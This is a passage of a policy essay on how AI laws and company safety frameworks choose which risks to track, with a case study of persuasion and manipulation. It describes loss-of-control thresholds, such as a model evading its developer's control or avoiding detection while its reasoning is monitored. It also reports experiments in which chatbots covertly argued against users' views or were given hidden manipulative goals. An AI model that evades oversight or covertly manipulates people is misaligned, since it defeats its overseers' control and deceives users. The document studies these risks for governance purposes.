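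#### Why the drafters narrowed it further

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says its list of risks was "sharpened" to focus on those specific to high-impact capabilities. It describes some of the omitted risks as serious but better addressed by other laws, and mentions the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

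The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, thought this was wrong in law and in practice. CDT (2024) had already asked the drafters to weigh the probability and severity of each risk explicitly, because it suspected that they were including theoretical dangers solely because of their potential scale. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that a risk now counted only if the model was advanced enough for the rules to apply and the risk came specifically from what made the model advanced.

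The second hurdle is in the Act, which says "specific to the high-impact capabilities", so the drafters' reading is a natural one. CDT's stronger evidence is in the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles. These name harmful bias and discrimination among the risks to consider, and they treat systemic risk as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. CDT also cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. If that pattern holds generally, some discrimination comes from increased capability.

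CDT was more convincing about the gaps in the other laws. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers and doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. The gap is probably wider for structural harms. Privacy and discrimination have laws written for them, but none of the laws the drafters named addresses whether a ministry can still work without AI.

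Optional risks also got less scrutiny. CDT pointed out that the third draft required developers to define an unacceptable level only for the compulsory risks, and required outside assessors to examine only the risks the developer had selected.

The Chairs kept the scope narrow so that demanding rules would not apply to companies whose models added nothing new. In a statement published with the European Commission's final text, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that mark within a few years. They asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to "risks that are specific to the frontier of capabilities".

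That is a good argument for limiting which companies must comply, but a weaker one for limiting which harms a leading company must consider, since OpenAI or Google could assess its effect on public institutions without burdening small firms. The Chairs themselves warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to scan the frontier of AI development and think about what it meant for the Office's work, and they recommended creating a foresight unit.

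The final Code is somewhat broader than the third draft. The drafters added concentration of power and public mental health to the examples, and required signatories to draw on the examples when compiling their lists. They did not bring back human agency or reliance on a few models.

### What signatories have found

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

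No good public evidence yet shows that the open search has led a signatory to identify a structural harm. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes a year of "technical compliance dialogues" in which developers gave the AI Office information and improved their practices. Officials expect to keep relying mainly on these dialogues and to use formal powers where dialogue isn't enough. The document gives no examples of risks that companies found beyond the specified four.

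Evidence may be lacking partly because assessments are not published. The second draft would have required signatories to publish redacted versions of their frameworks and model reports. The final Code requires them to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. CSET criticised this as a significant limit on public scrutiny. A company could therefore have assessed its model's effect on democratic institutions and told only the AI Office.

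Companies' publications suggest that most of their attention goes to the compulsory list. When OpenAI introduced the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for the EU and Californian rules, it named the four specified risks, though the word "including" left room for others. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared how companies looked for unknown risks before enforcement began. Anthropic's policy specified no measures for finding new risk domains before a release, and OpenAI relied on adversarial testing and rewards for reporting flaws. These methods, like other tests of a model, would probably miss a structural harm.

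The news site Blockport reports in *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* that OpenAI defines systemic risk as a model foreseeably causing more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. This threshold resembles California's and has no basis in the EU's definition. If OpenAI also applies it to the EU's open search, the search will exclude almost all slow harms before anyone has examined them.

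### The single-incident rule in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

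- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law's list does not include manipulation or automated AI research, although automated research might lead to a model that evades control. The law also excludes harm from information that was already publicly available in a similar form, and harm from lawful activity by the federal government.

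The words "single incident" exclude large harms that are spread across many small incidents. If 6,000 hospitals used the same model to help with diagnosis, and its mistakes contributed to one extra death in each hospital every year, the total would be 6,000 deaths a year. None of them would count towards the floor of 50, because each would be a separate incident, but a cyberattack that killed 51 people would count.

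The same applies to financial losses, because California's rule compares its $1 billion floor with the largest single incident rather than the total. If a model's bad advice cost four million small businesses $2,500 each, together they would lose $10 billion, ten times the floor, but each business's loss would be only 1/400,000 of the floor.

A lawyer might argue that the hospital deaths were all one incident if one faulty update caused them. That argument could bring some harms with a common technical cause over the floor, but it would not be enough in the hospital case, because a wrong diagnosis that a doctor accepts is not a weapon, a crime committed without oversight or an escape from control. The same two obstacles apply to gradual disempowerment, in which there is no single incident and people might hand over their influence to models that obey every instruction.

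The single-incident rule still has a reasonable justification. Suppose a billion people use a model, and each year it contributes to the death of one in every ten million of them. That is 100 deaths, twice the floor, yet the same model might have saved thousands of people. If legislators added up the deaths, almost any very popular product would count as catastrophic, so they would need a more complicated test that compared outcomes with and without the model. The rule avoids this and leaves ordinary accidents to product liability and medical regulation, which have long dealt with them. It works less well for harms with no identifiable victim to bring a case.

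The RAISE Act, as New York's lawmakers first passed it in June 2025, covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damages. It did not require the harm to come from a single incident. But the harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime for a person. The hospital deaths would not have met this definition either. Removing the words "single incident" from a law would therefore bring in few slow harms if the list of causes stayed the same.

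Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature to bring it closer to California's law. The amended Act uses a definition of catastrophic risk modelled on California's.

### What the British and American institutes test

Britain and the United States both have government institutes that test frontier models, but neither was set up with the power to stop a release. The harms they choose to test for still matter, because developers give them early access to models and their results often become the best public evidence about a model.

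The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It told the institute to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The institute's programme is broader than its new name suggests. Its research agenda includes human influence, which covers persuasion and emotional reliance on AI, and societal resilience, which concerns what happens as AI spreads through the economy and critical infrastructure. In December 2025 it reported that about a third of the people it surveyed in Britain had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the previous year. Most of the institute's work measures models, but this result is a societal indicator, which measures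 people. No threshold is attached to it, so a sharp rise would not oblige any developer to act.

The American institute has a narrower remit. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it to focus on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main examples. CAISI also assesses foreign AI systems for hidden vulnerabilities and malign influence. Its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek measured how often they repeated Chinese government narratives and how easily an attacker could hijack them.

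So CAISI studies one way that widespread use of a model could shape what people believe, but it treats this as a danger from a rival state. Cognitive concentration could come just as easily from popular American models with no political purpose.

### China's two lists

China requires developers to test for certain harms before launch, mostly related to content, and its national guidance lists a much broader range. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public generally have to pass a security assessment and register before launch if their services could influence public opinion. The technical standard for these assessments requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It covers 31 kinds of risk, including political content that violates "core socialist values", commercial wrongdoing, violations of personal rights, inaccurate answers and discrimination, which the EU's drafters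 removed from their own compulsory list.

The broader list is in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese standards bodies published in September 2025 under the direction of the country's internet regulator. It includes loss of control and misuse of knowledge about weapons. It also has a category for "derivative" risks, the secondary effects of AI on society, which include disruption to employment, dependence on humanlike chatbots, and people becoming less able to learn and create for themselves.

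The last of these overlaps with cognitive concentration, although people could lose the ability to think for themselves without their ideas becoming more alike. The framework also suggests grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. Under that approach, an ordinary model used in every school might deserve more attention than a highly capable one in a laboratory. The EU's requirement that a risk be specific to frontier models makes that conclusion much harder to reach.

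The framework is guidance and doesn't oblige a company to delay a release because of a derivative risk. In December 2025 the internet regulator proposed firmer duties for one of these harms. Providers of humanlike chatbots would have to assess how dependent each user was becoming and intervene in serious cases.

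## Why were these categories chosen?

The companies say they chose these categories because the dangers need action before a model is released. They say a single model could cause enormous harm that is either sudden or permanent, and that staff can test for the relevant abilities. OpenAI and Meta have published formal criteria similar to these, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind explain their choices more loosely.

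These are sensible reasons for keeping a list short, but applying them excludes most harms that build up slowly, as Meta acknowledges. Critics also suspect that companies prefer categories that don't interfere with their ordinary business, though the evidence for that is circumstantial.

### OpenAI's five criteria

In April 2025, OpenAI set five criteria that a danger must meet to become a Tracked Category, the kind that can hold back a release. It drew partly on the framework that Meta (2025) had published that February. The risk must be:

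1. **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** staff can build or adopt tests of abilities that "closely track" the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale and cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
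5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to repair it.

The plausibility criterion stops staff from spending months on a danger nobody can describe. It also makes it harder to include harms with many interacting causes, where a model is only one contributor and the outcome depends on the choices of thousands of organisations.

Measurability matters because a threshold is useless if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI uses the term more narrowly than usual, to mean that tests can measure the risk before a model is released. Job losses would fail this criterion even though governments publish unemployment figures every month, because no test before release can show how many employers will replace their staff with the model.

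Nuclear weapons show that this criterion can exclude even very severe harms. OpenAI moved them out of its top tier in 2025, citing the problem of classified information and pointing out that building a bomb also requires fissile material and specialised equipment. It still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building such weapons, and tests whether they do.

The framework requires a risk to be net new, which excludes problems that would exist without frontier AI. This probably rules out some harms that social media or simpler software already causes on a similar scale. However, an old crime can still qualify under the wording about scale and cost if AI makes it much cheaper to commit.

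The last criterion is that the harm must be sudden or permanent, because the only good opportunity to prevent such a harm is before the model is released. If a harm is slow and repairable, a company can withdraw the model or a government can pass a law once the damage becomes visible. A harm that took twenty years could still qualify if nobody could undo it, but that would be hard to prove in advance, since for most of those years there would seem to be plenty of time to change course.

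OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, even though it does not injure anyone by itself, because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could outpace the company's oversight, with severe consequences that it describes as "hard-to-predict". So a risk that OpenAI considers serious enough can qualify even when the harm would be indirect and its form is unknown, provided that staff can test for the capability that could lead to it.

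### How severe a harm must be

The severity floor, the minimum size of harm that a framework counts, varies widely. OpenAI's financial floor is at least a hundred times the $1 billion floor in California's law. OpenAI says it set a high floor so that the most severe risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude", and that it deals with many smaller harms by other means.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives a lower figure, describing large-scale economic damage as tens of billions of dollars. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper compares its figure with Britain's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. Google DeepMind's glossary distinguishes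 "significant" from "severe" harm but doesn't give a number for either.

*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes Anthropic's 2023 policy, which gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. The devastation also had to be "directly caused by an AI model" and could not have happened without it. Instead of giving figures, Anthropic now uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and deliberately adopts no statutory definition.

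The newer wording is broader because it doesn't require a specific number of deaths or a direct cause. But Anthropic's current table of thresholds doesn't include harms that build up across society, so the high minimum severity is not the main obstacle for such harms. OpenAI's definition also doesn't require the deaths or losses to happen in a single incident. A diffuse harm could therefore easily be large enough and still not meet the criteria for measurability or timing.

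Kasirzadeh objects that the companies never properly justified these numbers. Choosing between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths, for example, involves a judgement about the value of human life, and it is unclear why a company should have the authority to make that judgement. A developer could also argue for a higher threshold to avoid stricter rules. A plain-language definition avoids false precision but gives the company even more room to decide which harms count.

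### Starting from outcomes or from paths

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to the document that influenced OpenAI, starts with the catastrophes Meta wants to prevent. Meta's staff then describe scenarios that could produce each one, identify the abilities a model would need, and test for them. Meta works in this order because it expects the outcomes to stay much the same while the abilities of models keep changing.

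Meta applies four criteria, which closely resemble OpenAI's. Measurability is not a separate criterion, but Meta counts a risk as plausible only if its staff can define at least one scenario that they can simulate. Meta says that some catastrophic harms may fail its criteria because they "unfold gradually" or are partly repairable. It considers these harms serious and leaves them to other safety processes. Of the companies, Meta states most clearly that a catastrophic harm can be excluded because it develops slowly.

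Two of Meta's categories show that the criteria can be interpreted broadly. One is large-scale fraud, in which AI runs thousands of fake accounts and holds long conversations with victims. Each victim's loss may be far from catastrophic, but Meta considers the combined loss. The other is loss of control, which Meta has added since METR's 2025 survey. For this category, Meta looks for failures in two safeguards, its ability to evaluate a model before deployment and its ability to monitor the model in operation. It assumes that if either fails, catastrophic harm would eventually follow, and it doesn't try to list every possible disaster or predict when one would happen.

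That second approach could also work for some structural harms. A company could watch for the failure of a safeguard that society depends on, such as court staff's ability to check an AI system's work, without predicting exactly what would go wrong afterwards. Such a failure would still be harder to measure, because the safeguard is outside the company.

Google DeepMind looks for the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow them. It chose its domains because early research suggested that serious risks were most likely to arise there. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) states that the company aims to address risks in proportion to their severity.

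This method works well when one ability separates a safe model from a dangerous one. It works less well for a harm that depends mostly on how many people use a model and what they stop doing themselves. Google could foresee such a harm and still find no minimum set of abilities to test for.

### How the list took shape

The categories grew out of research on misuse and accidents. They came before the criteria, so companies did not choose them by applying criteria to a full catalogue of AI harms. Dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents was already common when *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) criticised the division as incomplete.

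In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research groups published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The paper proposed testing whether a model has dangerous abilities and whether it is inclined to use them for harm, and using the results to inform decisions about training, deployment and security. Its examples of dangerous abilities were hacking and manipulation. Most frameworks now cover hacking, but few cover manipulation.

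Anthropic's first policy followed that September. According to Kasirzadeh, it identified two main sources of catastrophe: people misusing a model, and a model acting autonomously. The British government chose almost the same pair for the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November.

*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, defined AI safety broadly enough to include psychological and economic harm at any scale, from one person to the whole world, but limited the summit to misuse and loss of control. The government acknowledged misinformation, discrimination and mass automation as risks, but thought existing processes could address them best, including work at the OECD and the Council of Europe and each country's own policies.

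Focusing on two subjects was reasonable for a two-day meeting of about 100 people, but it is a weaker basis for a company policy that lasts for years, since a company has time to consider more. Some participants at Bletchley raised the omitted harms. In the chair's statement, the UK government reported suggestions that AI's wider effects might be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs summaries* (2023) record a call to work out how society can avoid "overreliance", because some decisions should not be handed to an AI system.

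That concern is similar to institutional dependency. Six months later, in Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks but only to research societal ones.

By June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum had described an emerging consensus on three domains: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and dangerous autonomous behavior by models. Every member's framework covered at least two. The Forum also listed four features that make a risk suitable for a framework. They closely match OpenAI's criteria, except that the Forum asks for a "credible" path to harm and has no separate requirement for measurability. It adds that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely.

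The consensus is mostly among the companies themselves. The Forum based its report on the frameworks of its members, who had been reading and borrowing from one another. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the list is complete than it would be if six groups had reached it independently.

### The case for a short list

**Focus.** *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone who developed the idea with METR, lists creating "forcing functions" as one of the original goals. If a company's own policy says that it can't safely train a certain model without certain protections, its staff have a strong reason to build those protections in time. A policy with fifty loosely defined harms would probably put much less pressure on staff, because they could always point to progress on some of the harms.

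OpenAI's experience with Astra supports this argument. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company needed only a few days of test results to decide that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and it announced this the next day. It could move quickly because it had already decided what level of ability would be alarming.

Developers chose these categories partly because their risks are easier to test. A rule that can delay a product worth billions of dollars needs evidence that people inside and outside the company can check. Otherwise, executives will ignore the rule or argue about it indefinitely. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that safety engineering relies on defined thresholds and on tests of whether protections work. These methods are easier to apply to a model's help with making a nerve agent than to its effect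 on public life.

Developers have limited power over some harms. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor its users and protect its weights from theft, but it has much less control over whether a hospital keeps enough trained staff to work without AI. Anthropic makes a similar argument about catastrophic risks, which also depend on what its competitors do.

Labour, competition and discrimination law already cover some of the harms that frameworks leave out, and elected governments have a better claim than a company to decide how much a country should rely on AI. The Frontier Model Forum notes that people in different cultures may see some AI risks differently, whereas governments generally agree that the dangers in frameworks are unacceptable. A company can more easily justify stopping a release over the risk of a biological weapon than over its own view of how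 citizens should think.

Existing rules can be a reason to include a risk or to leave it out, though. The Forum says established international laws and norms make the listed risks easier to govern, while the British government cited existing processes as a reason to leave other risks off the agenda. So each harm has to be checked to see whether anyone outside the company is actually dealing with it.

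### Objections

The most common criticism is that companies treat a harm as less important if they can't yet test for it. OpenAI addresses this with its Research Categories, which cover risks it doesn't yet track. But all five concern what a single model can do or is inclined to do, so even these categories leave out harms that arise from widespread adoption.

Choices about scope also tend to reinforce themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that the planning stage determines which impacts a company emphasises, whom it consults, which tools it uses and how it measures success. A company that begins with biological weapons will hire biologists and build biology tests. A few years later it will have excellent evidence about biological risks and very little about harms in hospitals or courts, which will make biological risk look like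 the more rigorous subject.

Kasirzadeh adds that a framework built around individual models can miss a catastrophe with several contributors. Widespread automation in many domains might add up to a disaster even if every model stayed below its threshold. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating interactions between models and long causal chains, but concedes that predicting indirect effects over long periods is enormously complex and that any such tool would need rigorous testing. That concession lends some support to the companies, because it is hard to see how a release decision could depend on harms that specialists can't yet model.

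Other critics objected to the emphasis on harms that had not yet happened. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported that trade unions and campaigners called Bletchley a "missed opportunity", partly for this reason. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warned that a definition of AI safety based mainly on extreme risks would exclude every existing AI system and concentrate resources on speculative problems.

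Part of that warning is now out of date. By August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest threshold for hacking, so the extreme risks are no longer hypothetical enough to dismiss. But the Institute also worried that harms with good evidence behind them, such as biased systems, would be neglected, and progress in hacking does not address that concern.

### Did companies choose categories that suit them?

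The documented reasons for choosing these categories are mostly those given in the criteria. For example, when OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it dropped persuasion, which it said did not fit those criteria.

Any claim that self-interest shaped the choice of categories is an inference from companies' incentives. A company can reduce the risk from biological weapons by blocking a tiny fraction of requests, with little effect on ordinary customers. If the harm comes from millions of people relying on its product, the obvious remedy is for them to rely on it less. A company therefore has a financial reason to prefer categories like biological weapons, whatever its staff believe.

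The order of events fits the suspicion that OpenAI wrote its five criteria to justify a list it already liked. Its first framework, from late 2023, already had tracked categories, but OpenAI did not publish the criteria until 2025. The blogger thezvi complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the revision "downgraded and excluded" key risk areas. But the timing would also make sense if OpenAI had learned from using the framework in the meantime, as it says it did.

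Companies that cared only about convenience would probably have avoided several of the categories in these frameworks. All three leading companies list automated AI research, which is among the most valuable things a frontier developer could achieve. OpenAI slowed its own training partly because of its threshold for hacking. Google added manipulation in 2025, and Meta has added loss of control. The companies' published documents also don't show that any of them left out a harm to protect its revenue. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that criteria which exclude slow harms are convenient for developers, and that outsiders had little say in writing them.

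### What misuse and accidents leave out

Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered a deeper explanation for the gap years before the first framework existed. They argued that people who think about misuse look for a malicious user, while people who think about accidents look for a system that behaved in an unintended way. Both groups, they said, focus on the last step in a chain of causes and then recommend measures for that step, such as restricting dangerous technology or making systems more robust.

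Technology can also cause harm by changing the situation in which people make decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the example of Europe's railways before the First World War. Because timetables interlocked, a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still disagree about how much the railways mattered. But if this account is right, the railways contributed to the war even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them.

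They describe a similar possibility for AI. If AI makes it much easier to track another country's missiles and submarines, that country may fear losing its ability to retaliate after an attack and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI weapons. A developer testing the model that analysed the tracking data would find nothing wrong with it, because the model would be working well.

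Structure affects ordinary accidents too. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators initially blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing their unit. Better engineering alone would not have removed those pressures. Fear of falling behind can likewise affect how carefully a frontier AI company applies its own framework.

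Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose telling the perspectives apart by asking whether changing the behaviour of one person or organisation would greatly reduce the danger. If it would, it makes sense to focus on that person or organisation. With a structural risk, such a change would leave the danger roughly the same. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to find out why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

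This test explains why frameworks miss structural risks, since a release decision is one company's choice about one model, but it also explains why adding those risks might achieve little. If Anthropic withheld a model because public bodies were becoming too dependent on AI, those bodies could buy a similar one from OpenAI or Google. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed collective remedies, such as shared norms and institutions, and wanted social scientists and historians to help design them.

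But a company's limited power to prevent a harm is not a sufficient reason to leave it out. Anthropic can't keep catastrophic risk low on its own either, yet it includes those risks in its framework. A company could treat a structural harm the same way, by publishing its assessment of the danger and its advice for the whole industry, even if no single release decision would prevent the harm.

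## What does the case of persuasion show about how a category is dropped or added?

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category from December 2023 until April 2025. It named persuasion again in May 2026, almost certainly because European rules required it, but without a threshold or a pre-release test. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation, which is much the same ability, in September 2025.

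Researchers have since found in large experiments that AI models persuade people better than expert humans do once a conversation on the subject begins. But such conversations seem to be rare when people use chatbots for their own purposes. A model's persuasive skill is therefore a poor guide to the harm it will do, though that is a weak reason not to measure that skill.

### How OpenAI used to track it

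In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), persuasion was one of four tracked categories. OpenAI was mainly worried about cost. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human work, such as a long personal conversation or a polished podcast, whereas a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill for almost nothing. So the company graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could match:

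- Low: a low-quality article.
- Medium: typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person.
- High: a "country-wide change agent", who could dramatically affect elections.
- Critical: content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

OpenAI could release a model only if safeguards kept its risk rating at medium or below. The document includes an example in which staff rate a new model high for persuasion and hold back its release until safeguards lower the rating. It also sketches possible tests, such as whether the model's writing increases donations to charity, or whether a digital "friend" changes someone's politics more than a human one would. The results are placeholders, but the tests show what OpenAI thought it could measure.

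The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, took the danger seriously at the time. The Decoder quoted him as saying he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it did at general intelligence.

### The removal and the return

OpenAI removed the persuasion category on 15 April 2025. It argued that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion did not fit its new criteria for tracking a risk. It did not specify which of the five criteria persuasion failed to meet, and it did not make persuasion one of its new Research Categories.

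OpenAI moved persuasion to its other policies. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists these as its rules for how models should behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. OpenAI also supported state legislation on tracing where content came from.

When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, drafts of the EU's Code of Practice already listed manipulation as a risk that developers must assess, and the final Code kept it in July 2025. On 22 September, Flynn and colleagues announced Google DeepMind's new threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in particular high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

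Google DeepMind still labels its manipulation threshold exploratory, but applies the same release rules to it as to its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. Google accepts that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly than some other harms and that society could defend itself, so it concludes that models that reach the threshold don't need security measures that would greatly slow innovation. Google therefore treats slowness as a reason for lighter protection, whereas OpenAI's criteria exclude a slow harm from tracking if people could repair it. A company could apply Google's reasoning to other slow harms too.

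OpenAI named manipulation again on 28 May 2026, in its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Most of the loss-of-control tiers are exploratory, but they still have definite criteria. For example, a model is in the second tier if it matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection, even when overseers monitor its reasoning.

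The section on manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI says its approach is exploratory because the field is so new, although it had published four levels for persuasion more than two years earlier. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but not for manipulation. It believes that monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing before release.

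The four questions give a different set of answers at each stage:

| Policy | Does it name the harm? | Threat model and threshold? | Does anyone measure it? | Can the result change a release decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Yes | Yes, four levels | Yes | Yes, at "high" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Only to exclude it | No | Research and misuse investigations, outside the framework | Not under the framework |
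| Google DeepMind, since September 2025 | Yes | Yes, exploratory | Yes, with human participants | Yes |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Yes | A short description, no threshold | Mainly by monitoring after release | Only under a general rule |

Under the general rule in the last row, OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. This rule covers manipulation in principle, but without a tier or an estimate, it is hard to see what result would trigger it.

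### How persuasive the models are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

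The models beat randomly recruited people by 8.2 percentage points. They also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back after practising against the AI that had beaten them, and they still lost by 4.1 points.

The debaters were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers forced it to write at human length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were very poor at noticing when their partner had made things up.

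The AI was also more persuasive when real money was involved. In the final experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and a conversation with the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

These models were clearly above "medium" on OpenAI's old scale, since that level required a model only to match a randomly chosen person. It is harder to judge whether they reached "high", which required matching a national campaigner. A campaigner's influence depends on audience size as well as skill, and a test of single conversations measures only skill.

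When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

### How often persuasion reaches anyone

In these experiments, the researchers chose a subject and paid people to discuss it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when users choose what to talk about. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it as an everyday assistant.

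After four weeks, the researchers changed the chatbot's instructions for some users. For the next eight weeks, it quietly argued against each of these users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), an effect so small that it may be zero. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have shifted about 1% of voters and the open conversation 21%.

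This is partly because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the covert group had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention.

Rarity doesn't explain the whole gap. Being assigned to the covert group raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If those conversations had worked as well as the open one, the average effect would have been about 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 standard deviations, five times what the researchers found. The covert message was also weaker, typically about 50 words on basic income in a conversation about something else.

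Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade users would probably lose customers.

This is good evidence against the fear that a company could easily change a country's politics by editing a chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence about other ways AI could influence politics. Velez and colleagues studied one fairly obscure issue, and they did not train the model to be more persuasive. Their chatbot also waited for users to speak, whereas a political campaign or a foreign influence operation can start the conversation itself. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and influence operations already use AI to exchange messages with the public. Even a very small effect could also decide a close election.

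### What Google's tests can and cannot detect

The studies behind Google's evaluations come closest to a test a company could run before a release. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one version, and in another gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read one-sided information cards instead.

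The researchers recorded whether people changed their minds and whether they acted on it, for example by signing a petition or risking part of a bonus. They distinguished manipulation, which bypasses a person's ability to reason, from honest persuasion with facts.

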